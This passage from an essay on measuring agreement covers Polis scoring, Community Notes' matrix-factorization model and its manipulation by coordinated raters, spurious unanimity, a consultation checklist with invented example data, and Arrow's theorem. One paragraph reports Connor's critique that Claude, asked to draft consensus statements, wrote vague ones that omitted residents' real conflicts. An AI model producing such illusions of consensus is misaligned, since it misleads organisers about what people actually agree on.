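P overtakes Q once p drops below about 0.84, so even a mild concern for the less satisfied group changes the order. The value of p also determines whether a small group has a veto. When p is zero or below, a statement that nobody in a group accepts scores zero, however small the group is, but when p is between 0 and 1, the group has no such veto. With p = ½, the statement that 95 people accept and a separate group of five rejects scores 0.95² = 0.90, well above the 0.60 for a statement with 60% support in every group.

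### Working with missing votes

Unlike Polis, Blair and colleagues don't fill in missing votes. They calculate the rate for x among people who accept y using only those who voted on both, which can leave very few people. In a Polis consultation on Seattle's $15 minimum wage, 339 participants cast 15.7% of the possible votes on 54 statements. If the missing votes were random, about 0.157² × 339 ≈ 8 people would have voted on any given pair, or around four on each side of a split. Averaging over 53 splits reduces some of the error, but the lower of two noisy rates still tends to fall below the true lower rate.

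They prove that the estimates approach the true scores as participation grows. For pairwise disagreement, it is enough to have

n = 9,000 × ln(m/δ) / (ε²γ³)

participants to keep the error for a statement below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here γ is a lower limit on two things: the share of people who vote on each statement, and the size of the smaller side of each split. In the Seattle case γ can be at most 0.157, so an error below 0.1 with 95% probability would require more than 1.6 billion participants. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that such worst-case figures are out of reach and use the formula to show what matters. Doubling the number of statements in this example would raise the requirement by only about 10%, while halving γ would multiply it by eight. The proof also assumes that the chance of a vote depends on the statement and not on the person. If members of B skip a statement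 more often than members of A, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Tests on elections and Polis data

Blair and colleagues compared Polis's product score with two scores averaged over splits, the lower rate and pairwise disagreement. To avoid missing votes, they used ballots collected during the French presidential elections of 2002 (2,597 voters, 16 candidates) and 2007 (2,836 voters, 12 candidates). On each ballot, the voter had marked every candidate they approved of.

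In 2002, the lower rate and Polis's product both ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement first, with 30% approval. Pairwise disagreement ranked Lionel Jospin first, with 40% approval but less varied supporters. Either choice is defensible, since neither candidate had both higher approval and more varied supporters. Polis's product is harder to defend in 2007, when it ranked the centrist François Bayrou 11th out of 12 and put first a candidate with lower approval and less varied supporters. Both of the new scores ranked Bayrou first, with 47% approval and supporters from across the political range.

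They then deleted votes and checked how closely each score's ranking matched the one it had produced from the complete ballots. Both new scores stayed close. Polis's product score got noticeably worse once fewer than half the votes remained. When the researchers simulated how Polis chooses which statements to show, the product score's ranking at low voting rates was negatively correlated with its ranking from the full data. The median Polis dataset in the public collection they used contains 15.5% of the possible votes.

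This test is probably too hard on Polis. With 12 candidates and a random 15.5% of votes kept, only two or three of the 2,836 voters would have the seven votes that Polis requires. Real consultations have far more statements, so 15% of them can easily be 20 or more votes. On three smaller datasets, from a poster competition and a choice of university tutorials, the three scores largely agreed, and Polis's was nearly as stable as the others. The test also measures only consistency, so a score that ignored the votes and ranked candidates alphabetically would get a perfect result.

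In the Seattle consultation, each score ranked a different statement first. The claim that no business should be able to pay less than a livable wage (63% agreement) ranked first on the lower rate. A statement calling the policy a good if imperfect start on income inequality (72%) ranked first on pairwise disagreement, and a worry that customers would spend less as prices rose (59%) ranked first on Polis's product. The livable wage claim had more support and more varied supporters than the worry about spending. The first statement is a moral principle, the second a verdict on a policy and the third largely a prediction. Two groups can agree on a prediction without sharing any value, and no formula applied to votes can detect this.

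### Choosing a score

When a few known parties are negotiating and each must consent, the best score is the lowest agreement rate among them. The parties exist before anyone votes, so the choice of clustering method can't change them, and a result such as "at least 84% agree on every side" needs no explanation. The analyst should keep the number of groups small and make sure each has enough members for a reliable rate.

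Polis's product score is useful for drawing up a shortlist while a consultation is running. Before publishing the list, the organiser should recalculate it with another reasonable partition and keep the statements that rank high both times. If the parties are unknown and the opinion groups keep changing, averaging over splits is safer. Using the lower of the two sides' agreement rates in each split then suits a search for shared values, because a statement needs support on both sides of each dispute. Pairwise disagreement suits a search for proposals that could hold a broad coalition together, where the total number of supporters matters too. A ministry that has to act and doesn't want 5% of people to be able to block it could use a p-mean with p between 0 and 1, provided it announces p before seeing the votes.

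Organisers should publish each group's support rate next to whichever score they use. A product of 0.45 can come from 67% support in both groups, or from 100% in one and 45% in the other, in which case most of the second group has not accepted the statement.

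## Scoring agreement without fixed groups

Konya and colleagues drew some of their statements from a method that places each person on a scale instead of in a group. The method comes from Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X (formerly Twitter) and the largest working system that rewards agreement across camps. Volunteers write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public if enough raters with different points of view find it helpful. The system is far bigger than any consultation. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings that 1.1 million people gave to 2.3 million notes.

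### How the model works

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's first name, predict the rating that rater u gives to note n as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean. The rater intercept iᵤ is high for people who rate most notes helpful. The factors fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept iₙ is the support that remains after the model accounts for the other terms, and is used as the note's score.

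The technique is called matrix factorization because it approximates a huge, mostly empty table of ratings with a few numbers, called factors, for each row and column. Film services use it to predict what a subscriber will like, so they mainly need the product of the factors. Community Notes uses the factors themselves to estimate how much of a note's support comes from people who share its viewpoint.

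Suppose the overall mean is 0.4, the rater intercepts are zero, and the raters form two camps with factors of +1 and −1.

| | Average rating, camp at +1 | Average rating, camp at −1 | Intercept | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

For note 2, the equations are 0.4 + i + f = 1.0 and 0.4 + i − f = 0.2, so i = 0.2 and f = 0.4. Only note 1 passes an intercept threshold of 0.40. If 90 of 100 raters belonged to the first camp, note 2 would have the higher plain average (0.92 versus 0.90), but the intercepts would stay the same.

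In this example the intercept is the midpoint between the two camps' averages, minus 0.4. It therefore penalises uneven support less than the lowest rate or the product does. A note with averages of 1.0 and 0.6 gets the same intercept as one with 0.8 in both camps, whereas the product is slightly higher for the even note. The high threshold is the main protection for the less favourable camp. With a mean of 0.4, a note can reach an intercept of 0.40 only if both camps give it an average of at least 0.6. A threshold of 0.20 would accept a note with averages of 1.0 and 0.2.

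The example leaves out regularization, a penalty on large values that keeps the model from reading too much into a few ratings. The full model minimises

sum of (actual − predicted)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, which matters most when only one camp has rated a note. If everyone in the camp at +1 rates a note 1.0 and nobody in the other camp has rated it, any i and f that add up to 0.6 fit the ratings perfectly. The total penalty is smallest at i = 0.1 and f = 0.5, so viewpoint accounts for most of the support and the note stays far below the threshold. With equal penalties, i would be 0.3. Polis gives a group that hasn't voted a rate of ½.

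*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.40 as the usual intercept threshold for "helpful". *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) uses an intercept of −0.08 or lower for "not helpful". A note needs at least five ratings, and a rater's votes count only after they have cast ten. The deployed system also requires the note's factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and it runs the model separately on different regions and topics.

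X has since added a rule that does use two groups. According to X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to its public documentation, a note also counts as "not helpful" if at least three raters on each side of zero have rated it, neither side's average is above 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less. This rule detects notes that both sides reject, which the product and the lowest rate both miss. Of 1.85 million notes in January 2025, 7.9% were "helpful", 4.0% were "not helpful" and the other 88% needed more ratings.

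### Using it for moral claims

The equation needs only a table of who accepted what, so the ministry could fit it to its own votes, coding agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0. The rater intercept would correct for people who say yes to everything, but, like standardising, it could hide real moral differences.

The threshold does not apply here, because X chose it for its own raters and three-point scale. "Helpful" also does not mean the same as "I agree". People can find a note helpful because it cites a good source, even when they dislike its political implications, but a vote on R (a doctor may help a patient to die) is a vote on the disputed matter itself.

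Fact-checks can also be tested by experiment. Wojcik and colleagues showed notes to randomly chosen people and measured whether they became less likely to agree with the misleading claim. No comparable experiment could show that a moral statement with a high intercept is right. Even for facts, agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, cite a report in which 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never gained enough agreement for publication.

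### How long the agreement lasts

X keeps collecting ratings after it displays a note, and a displayed note can lose its status. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) tracked 437,396 notes from late 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later disappeared. Notes disappeared more often when the post was about health or politics, or came from an influential account.

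To find out why, Chuai and colleagues counted ratings in 15-minute intervals before and after a note was displayed, and compared each rater's past ratings with those of the note's writer. Ratings increased sharply once a note appeared in public. Raters who had usually agreed with the writer added support, while those who had usually disagreed added negative ratings. The researchers estimate that this second group accounts for a substantial part of the disappearances.

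X may have been right to take the notes down, since the first few raters may have been unusually friendly to a note and the later ones may have corrected a mistake. Or opponents may have reacted to seeing the note displayed, and would have rated it more favorably if they had seen it earlier. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right, because X didn't choose at random which notes to display.

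The figure may also be out of date. By March 2025, X was holding every note back for at least 30 minutes, and for up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicted that the note would lose its status. X also locks the status of most notes after two weeks. A simpler remedy for a consultation is to close the vote before announcing which statements did well.

### A second line of disagreement

X's model gives each rater and each note a position on a single axis, so it can represent only one line of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one axis is enough. They hid 2% of the 55.7 million ratings in a smaller release of the data, fitted the model to the rest with different numbers of axes, and measured how well it predicted the hidden ratings.

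| Axes | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|
| 0 (intercepts only) | 0.3771 |
| 1 | 0.3085 |
| 2 | 0.2899 |
| 3 | 0.2892 |

The second axis cuts the error by a further 6%, about a quarter of the first axis's reduction, and the third adds almost nothing. When the ratings were shuffled at random and two axes were fitted again, the second axis no longer improved the predictions, but the two axes still split the variation in the notes' positions evenly. An analyst who judged the second axis by its share of that variation would therefore find one even in random ratings.

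To test whether the second axis reflected only what the notes were about, Andreou and Sirivianos left out all notes on COVID and Ukraine, estimated the raters' positions from eight other topics, and then used them to predict ratings on the two omitted topics. The second axis improved the predictions more than the first on both topics, so people evidently carry a second viewpoint from one subject to another.

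The content of that viewpoint is less certain. The first axis looks like left against right. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions because notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it, but they didn't ask raters about their trust. The test on missing topics doesn't show whether they are right, because the second axis in that fit matched both axes of the main fit about equally well.

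Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people on the first axis, X published 71.5% of those nearest the centre of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. The evidence doesn't suggest that using a single axis caused this difference. The notes furthest from the centre had equally low intercepts in a two-axis model, so X's rule would have rejected them anyway. But the one-axis model doesn't show why they scored low. It treats them as mildly unpopular, when people at one end of the second axis support them.

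A worse problem for a search for shared values is that a statement can pass even though a united minority rejects it. Suppose 10 of the ministry's hundred participants think taxes are already too high and reject P, which calls for better pain relief even at the cost of higher taxes. The other 90 accept it. Assisted dying divides the hundred into two camps of 50, with five of the tax opponents in each, so P has 90% support in both camps. With a mean of 0.4, P's intercept is 0.5 and its factor is zero, so it passes. The ten objections remain only as prediction errors, five in each camp, and the score doesn't show that the ten people share the same complaint.

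If we add a second axis, with the tax opponents at −1 and everyone else at +1, the model has to satisfy 0.4 + i + f = 1 and 0.4 + i − f = 0. The intercept then falls to 0.1 and P fails. A real fit might place the ten opponents elsewhere and lower the intercept less. It would also need several statements about taxes to find the axis, because one statement isn't enough to show that ten people share a viewpoint.

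Andreou and Sirivianos point out that if a second axis is added, requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than X's present rule, while accepting agreement across either one would be looser. They leave the choice open. Requiring both is the better choice for finding values that everyone shares, though fewer statements will pass.

### Coordinated raters

Nearly every voting rule is vulnerable to strategic voting, and people have a strong reason to try it when a system decides what millions of people see. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful". The note had earned "helpful" status within about three hours and lost it about a day later. This doesn't prove that the appeal caused the loss. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals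 by this channel and one other.

Bridging should make it harder to promote a note, since extra votes from one camp barely raise the intercept. Selvam and colleagues tested whether a coordinated group could still fake agreement between camps. They ran simulations on X's data from January 2025, using notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores. Fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of these notes over the threshold. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can, in rare cases, raise a note's score.

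Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system well and have an interest in its reputation. The simulations covered only the core model and ignored ratings that arrive after a note is displayed. The full system also checks for groups of accounts that rate together, predicts which notes are likely to change status, and waits for more ratings before it confirms a provisional result. Selvam and colleagues say that X has deployed further defences in response to their findings.

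An open consultation is less able than X to detect coordinated voting, because most participants vote once and the organiser has little past behaviour to check. A ministry that invites a random sample is much less exposed to coordination, because a group can't easily get its members selected.

### After the end of majority rule

Until 28 February 2022, the system displayed a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the switch to the new model with the seven months after, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. They fitted the same model to both periods and mapped who rated whose notes positively or negatively.

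Contributors' positions became less sharply divided into two camps. A measure of how cleanly the network of ratings splits into two opposing sides fell from 0.740 to 0.649. The share of negative relations between contributors rose from 0.320 to 0.390, so people criticised one another more, but the criticism was less often between the two camps. One possible reason for the criticism is that new contributors must earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdict, and spotting a flaw in a note takes less work than checking its sources.

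The study's title attributes the change to the algorithm, but the design cannot establish this because there was no comparison group and the number of contributors was growing. The decline was gradual, which could mean that people slowly adapted to the new rule or that the membership changed. The results held up among people who contributed in both periods, which is evidence against the membership explanation. The change was in how people rated notes, and their political opinions may have stayed the same.

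The evidence that the notes also got better is weak. Ten outside evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but a difference that large could easily be chance in a sample of this size (p = 0.155).

### Positions compared with groups

A person near the middle of the Polis map can switch groups after a single vote, which changes the acceptance rates of both groups. In a model with positions, the same vote moves the person only slightly. Nobody has to choose a number of groups or fill in missing votes, since the model uses positions instead of groups and fits only the ratings that people gave. Positions suit opinions that vary gradually between two extremes, as they did on the second axis that Andreou and Sirivianos found. On the first axis, however, raters with at least 50 ratings formed two camps.

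Outsiders can also check the results more easily. X publishes its code and ratings, whereas Gelauff couldn't recover the groups that Polis had reported. When Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a one-axis model to X's public data, a note that X had published scored higher than one it had rejected in 99.3% of possible pairs. The figure was 88.0% when they compared published notes with all others. In their two-axis fit, resampling the notes 400 times typically moved the main axis by only 0.14 degrees.

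Much of this stability comes from the quantity of data. Even X has kept to one axis for fear of overfitting (mistaking noise for a pattern). A typical consultation has only a few hundred participants, so the fit would be far less certain. A few very active raters also supply most of X's ratings, so the axes may describe their disputes better than other people's. And the model doesn't correct for what people choose to rate. Wojcik and colleagues cite evidence that contributors prefer to rate notes written from the opposing side.

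Neither approach can count agreement from people who never vote. X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes, largely because Greek notes had fewer ratings (typically 19, compared with 37 overall). After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos put the Greek figure at 11.68%.

Anyone can understand a rate of agreement in each group, while an intercept of 0.43 means little to people who haven't seen the equation. Groups can also reveal a minority like the ten tax opponents, if the clustering separates them from everyone else. A ministry with plenty of votes could rank its statements by intercept, keep a second axis if it improves predictions of hidden votes, and publish the acceptance rate at both ends of each axis. The objection to higher taxes would then appear as a low rate of support for P at one end of the second axis.

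## Telling real agreement from averaged disagreement

Suppose fifty people answer a question at 1 on a seven-point scale and fifty answer at 7. Their average is 4, the same as if all hundred had answered 4. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, distinguishes the two cases. It is 9 when the group is split, because everyone is 3 points from the mean, and 0 when everyone answers 4.

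Between these extremes, the variance can mislead too. If people spread themselves evenly over all seven points, the variance is 4. It is also 4 if half of them answer 2 and half answer 6, but only then are there two camps. An organiser therefore needs to look at how many people chose each point. Developers who train a reward model (the component that scores a language model's answers) on pooled preferences also lose this information.

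Votes to agree or disagree have no distribution beyond the rate of agreement, so the analyst has to compare groups. With agreement coded as 1 and disagreement as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), and it splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Σ w_g p_g(1 − p_g) + Σ w_g(p_g − p)²

Here p is the pooled rate, p_g is the rate in group g, and w_g is that group's share of the participants. The last sum is the disagreement between groups. In the ministry's consultation, it makes up 70% of the variance for R (a doctor may help a patient to die), 47% for Q (refusing treatment) and none for P (pain relief). If the groups are real, R's pooled rate of 56% is mostly an average of two opposed positions.

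It is harder to tell when most people in every group do vote yes, but the votes don't express a shared value.

### Statements that each group reads differently

Suppose the ministry adds the statement "Dying people deserve dignity", and 95% of each group accepts it. Most of A take dignity to mean choosing when to die, while most of B take it to mean that no doctor may end a life. The statement scores higher than P on both the product and the lowest rate, but the ministry can't use it to decide what to do.

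Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, warns that language models could produce "illusions of consensus" of this kind. She examines an experiment in which Polis's developers asked Anthropic's model Claude to write statements likely to win agreement, based on a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. One of Claude's six statements said that everyone wants a safe, supportive and thriving community. Connor compares the six with the ten statements by residents that had the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement. Claude's statements left out the conflicts in these ten, in which residents complained about cable companies' prices and about developers "calling the shots", and demanded that officials not vote on projects in which they have a stake.

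The developers never put the six statements to residents, so nobody knows how many votes they would have won. But people can agree widely on something specific. Of the 641 people who took a side on one of the residents' own statements, 612 (95%) wanted better traffic flow, "especially on Scottsville Road". These are pooled figures, and a road is an easier subject than euthanasia. Still, vague statements showed no advantage in the four Polis datasets mentioned earlier. Vagueness is therefore worth checking for in each statement, but it doesn't explain high scores in general.

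Vague wording can also be useful. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, points out that legislators have often been able to create regulatory agencies only because they agreed on words such as "feasible" or "reasonable" and left the meaning to people who had taken no part in the agreement. The ministry's own officials would have to decide what "dignity" means, and whichever meaning they chose, many participants would find they had voted for something they reject.

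### Principles that collide

People can also agree on a clear principle but divide over what it requires. In Sunstein's examples, people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, and favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. He quotes the judge Stephen Breyer on why the US Sentencing Commission fell back on past practice. Breyer suggested asking your friends to rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve, and predicted that the lists wouldn't match. Yet few of those friends would deny that worse crimes deserve heavier sentences.

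If 95% of each of the ministry's groups accepted both "Doctors should relieve suffering" and "Doctors should protect life", we couldn't tell from the votes which principle a person would give up when a dose that stops a patient's pain may also shorten their life.

### Agreement from opposed reasons

Sometimes people agree on an option only because they disagree about what it will lead to. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, though either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. A man who thinks he will win with probability p expects

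p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5

from the duel, so he prefers to fight if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. If each is 85% sure of winning, each expects 0.1 and both want the duel. But their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%, and here they add up to 170%. If both thought the odds were even, each would expect −2 and refuse.

The same is true with lower stakes. If the loser lost only 2 and each man were 90% sure of winning, each would expect to gain 0.7, but at even odds each would expect to lose 0.5. As long as the loser loses more than the winner gains, the two men can't both want to fight if they agree on the odds.

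Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that the duel shouldn't take place. In the 2001 draft, they add that society can be certain at least one man has the odds wrong, even if it can't judge who is right.

They take the term "spurious unanimity" for such cases from the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), he argues against the principle that society should prefer whatever all its members prefer. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a neighbour that is modernising fast. Everyone in the poor country wants the bridge. Some expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and ideas that the old way of life disappears, and they look forward to this. The others love that way of life and expect too little traffic to threaten it, so they just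 hope for some extra convenience. Mongin argues that a preference alone gives an outside funder no reason to build, so the funder must look at the people's reasons, which here conflict.

In his other version of the story, everyone knows for certain that the bridge will end the old way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. "Cynics" welcome the end of the old ways but see the convenience as a drawback, because they expect it to make the poor politically demanding. "Sentimentalists" value the convenience and regret the loss of the old ways. If each group scores the effect it prefers at +3 and the other at −1, both score the bridge at +2. Mongin holds that the funder still shouldn't treat their agreement as decisive.

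The case against building the bridge is weaker in this version, because nobody has made a mistake about the facts and each group gets more of what it wants. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) say that trade based on different tastes is widely accepted because tastes can't be wrong, while trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody is mistaken. So they want unanimity to count only if some shared belief could lead everyone to the same choice. The duel fails this test, and the bridge with known effects passes.

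Many philosophers would deny that moral values are like tastes in this respect. Even if they are, the cynics and sentimentalists agree on a bridge without sharing a value, because they disagree about whether each of its effects is good. The sentimentalists would support a ferry that helped the poor and left the old ways intact, and the cynics would oppose it.

Opposed beliefs can also cancel out in expert judgments. Hill (2024), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, imagines two central bankers, Laura and Ray, who are considering a rise in interest rates:

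| | Limited effect on jobs | Limited effect on property | Limited effect on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura, a labour specialist | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ray, a property specialist | 10% | 90% | 9% |

They agree on 9% in the last column, so any weighted average of their answers is also 9%. But if the bank trusted each of them on their own subject and treated the two effects as independent, the figure would be 81%. A related problem is the discursive dilemma, in which majority verdicts on separate questions contradict one another. Hill proposes looking for agreement on a coherent set of judgments instead of on one question at a time, with people giving up the beliefs they are least sure of.

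A list of high-scoring statements may not form such a set. Connor quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a Dutch civic association. The association stopped using Polis after one trial, partly because he saw "no substantive connections" between the statements the platform had labelled as consensus.

People may even agree in both their beliefs and their values and still change their minds once they hear what the others know. Mongin shows this with an urn in which one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball in private, put it back, and then say whether the two of them drew an odd or even number of white balls. Someone who drew white will be 90% sure that the other person didn't, and will answer "odd". If both drew white, both answer "odd" and are wrong. Once they hear each other's answers, each can work out what the other drew, and both switch to "even".

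Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler addressed the duel by respecting unanimous preferences only where everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that this rule could still commit society to a preference that everyone would drop after pooling their information.

### Agreement from different but compatible reasons

Mongin defines spurious unanimity as agreement on a preference between people whose reasons differ. This covers a great many agreements that other writers admire.

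In *Justice As Fairness*, Rawls hopes that opposing religious and philosophical doctrines can all support the same political conception of justice, which he calls an overlapping consensus. For example, Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) suggests that Catholics might support it because of their natural law tradition, and secular humanists for reasons of their own. In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls contrasts this with a "mere modus vivendi", a settlement that rests on the parties' interests and lasts only while circumstances favour it. *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* explains that he expects an overlapping consensus to be more stable because people affirm it on moral grounds. A group that becomes more powerful would then still have a reason to honour it.

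Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, defends agreements in which people accept a result and a modest explanation for it without agreeing on any deeper theory. People may want to protect endangered species for different reasons, believing that we have duties to nature, that species keep ecosystems stable, or that obscure plants may yield medicines. Judges rely on such agreements because they have many cases and little time, and must keep working with colleagues whose basic convictions differ from theirs. They can also show respect by not attacking those convictions when the case doesn't require it. Sunstein says that people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. Rawls is more interested in people who disagree about particulars but can agree on abstract principles, and Sunstein accepts that this happens too.

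Mongin's argument covers fewer cases than his definition, so it doesn't defeat these views. It depends on reasons that contradict each other, as in the duel, where each man's reason for fighting implies that the other's is wrong. The reasons for protecting species all support the same policy and could all be true at once. Someone who wants to protect species for the medicines they provide has no reason to change sides on learning that a neighbour wants to protect them for the sake of ecosystems. Organisers should therefore worry much more about reasons that conflict than about reasons that merely differ.

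When people agree for different but compatible reasons, those reasons limit how far the agreement extends. If chemists find that a rare beetle contains nothing useful, people who wanted medicines from it lose their reason to protect it, while people who feel a duty to nature still have one. This limit is acceptable for Sunstein's judges, who only have to settle the case in front of them, but not for a ministry that wants to apply a shared value to new questions.

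The ministry still has the right to act on a unanimous vote. Mongin distinguishes what he is criticizing from the democratic principle that citizens may decide for themselves, and thinks that spurious agreement raises problems for that principle but does not refute it. The ministry could fund pain relief because people voted for it and still be wrong to announce that they share a value.

### A checklist

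Six tests can separate these cases:

| Test | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions by group | Whether most people in each group hold the position, or it is a midpoint between camps | What people think the statement means |
| More specific wordings | Whether agreement survives when the organiser spells out the vague terms | What people would give up for it |
| Forced trade-offs | Whether people still choose it over something else they value | Why they choose it |
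| Paraphrases by participants | Whether the groups understand the statement in the same way | Whether their reasons conflict |
| Stated reasons | Whether the reasons are the same, compatible or opposed | Whether people have given their real reasons |
| Repeat after discussion | Whether agreement survives when people hear one another's reasons and information | Whether people changed their votes because of arguments or social pressure |

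The first three tests fit into an ordinary survey. The others require somebody to read free text or run meetings, so it makes sense to save them for the few statements that score highest. There is no standard pass mark, and the organiser should choose one before seeing the results.

The trade-off test measures how highly people rank a value, so a statement can fail it and still express a shared value. For example, people may care about pain relief but care more about something else.

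When people's reasons include predictions, the organiser can ask whether they would still agree if those predictions proved false. Both duellists would say no. For the discussion, it's better to present reasons and evidence without vote totals, because Chen and colleagues found that the totals can sway people in the minority.

### Checking the pain relief statement

P, which calls for good pain relief even if taxes must rise, did best of the ministry's four original statements on both the product and the lowest rate. Like the rest of the ministry's data, the following figures are invented to show how the tests work.

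The ministry first asks for answers on a seven-point scale. In group A, the 45 people who accept P answer 5 or 6, and the other 15 answer 3. In group B, 30 people answer 7 and 10 answer 1. Three quarters of each group agree with P, so it isn't a midpoint between camps. But B's ten opponents object far more strongly than A's fifteen, and the ministry should find out why.

Next the ministry specifies what "good pain relief" includes. When the statement includes doses that may shorten life, support in B falls sharply. The ministry therefore writes a narrower version, N, and uses it for the remaining tests: "Everyone who is dying should have good pain relief, short of doses that may shorten life, even if each taxpayer pays €50 more a year."

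| Question | Agree in A (60 people) | Agree in B (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| P as first worded | 45 (75%) | 30 (75%) |
| P, including doses that may shorten life | 43 (72%) | 14 (35%) |
| N | 44 (73%) | 28 (70%) |
| N, if the money could shorten waits for surgery instead | 38 (63%) | 26 (65%) |
| N, if it had no effect on requests for help to die | 40 (67%) | 22 (55%) |
| N, after discussion | 41 (68%) | 24 (60%) |

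N loses some support when traded off against surgery but still passes. The ministry then asks 20 people from each group to explain N in their own words and say what would change for a patient. Seventeen in A and 18 in B give much the same answer, mainly more nurses and better access to medicines at home, so the two groups understand N in the same way.

The supporters' stated reasons are less reassuring. Most of N's supporters want to spare people suffering (30 of 44 in A and 16 of 28 in B). But the other 14 in A expect that doctors who talk openly about dying will come to support assisted dying, while the other 12 in B expect patients without pain to stop asking for help to die. These two groups support the same policy in the hope of opposite results, like the people who wanted the bridge. When the ministry asks everyone to assume that N would have no effect on requests for help to die, four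 of the 14 and six of the 12 withdraw their support.

Finally, the ministry brings members of both groups together, shows them the stated reasons and the evidence on how pain relief affects requests to die, and asks them to vote on N again. Support is lower than in the first vote, but a majority of each group still accepts N.

The ministry can report that most participants in both groups support N, and that these majorities don't depend on opposed predictions about assisted dying. The lowest rate behind this claim is 55% (22 of 40 people), well below the 75% that P won at the start. Even if B's members were a random sample of everyone who thinks as they do, the true rate among those people could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The ministry would need to ask more of them before claiming that most support N.

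## What no aggregation rule can deliver

The ministry now knows how widely each group accepts N, its reworded claim about pain relief. It may also want to rank several values, or to publish a set of judgments as the public's view. Either task needs an aggregation rule, and economists and philosophers have proved that every such rule fails in some cases. Most of these failures would occur even if everyone answered honestly.

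### Majorities that form a circle

Suppose three equal groups rank honesty, kindness and autonomy by how much they should matter when a doctor talks to a dying patient:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Honesty | Kindness | Autonomy |
| Group 2 | Kindness | Autonomy | Honesty |
| Group 3 | Autonomy | Honesty | Kindness |

Suppose two thirds of a group put honesty above kindness, two thirds put kindness above autonomy, and two thirds put autonomy above honesty. Each person's ranking can be consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

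Because of the circle, whoever arranges the votes can choose the winner. If the ministry first asks people to choose between honesty and kindness, honesty wins but then loses to autonomy. If the first vote is between honesty and autonomy, kindness is the final winner. Whichever value the ministry holds back for the second vote wins. The Borda count doesn't settle the matter either, because all three values get the same total when each person's first choice gets three points, the second two and the third one.

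When three people rank three values, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of social choice explains that this proportion grows with the number of people and options, so cycles would be common in large electorates if every combination were equally likely. But real opinions aren't random, and even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer. An organiser needn't expect cycles in the rankings they collect, but it's still worth checking for them.

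### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether some other rule could always turn people's rankings into a collective one. He required it to meet five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of rankings that people might submit.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
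- Weak Pareto: if everyone puts honesty above kindness, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the result's order of honesty and kindness depends only on how each person orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences always prevail.

He proved that no rule meets all five when there are more than two options. The proof tracks which sets of people have the power to decide. A set of people is decisive for a pair of values if the result matches their shared ranking of that pair even when everyone else disagrees. Weak Pareto implies that the set of all people is decisive.

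Suppose a set of people G is decisive for honesty over kindness. Suppose also that everyone in G ranks honesty first, kindness second and autonomy third, while everyone else ranks kindness first. The collective ranking must put honesty above kindness, because G decides that pair, and kindness above autonomy, because everyone agrees on it, so it must also put honesty above autonomy. This holds however the people outside G order honesty and autonomy, and by independence the collective ranking of those two values can depend only on how individuals order them. G is therefore decisive for honesty over autonomy too, and similar steps show that it is decisive for every pair.

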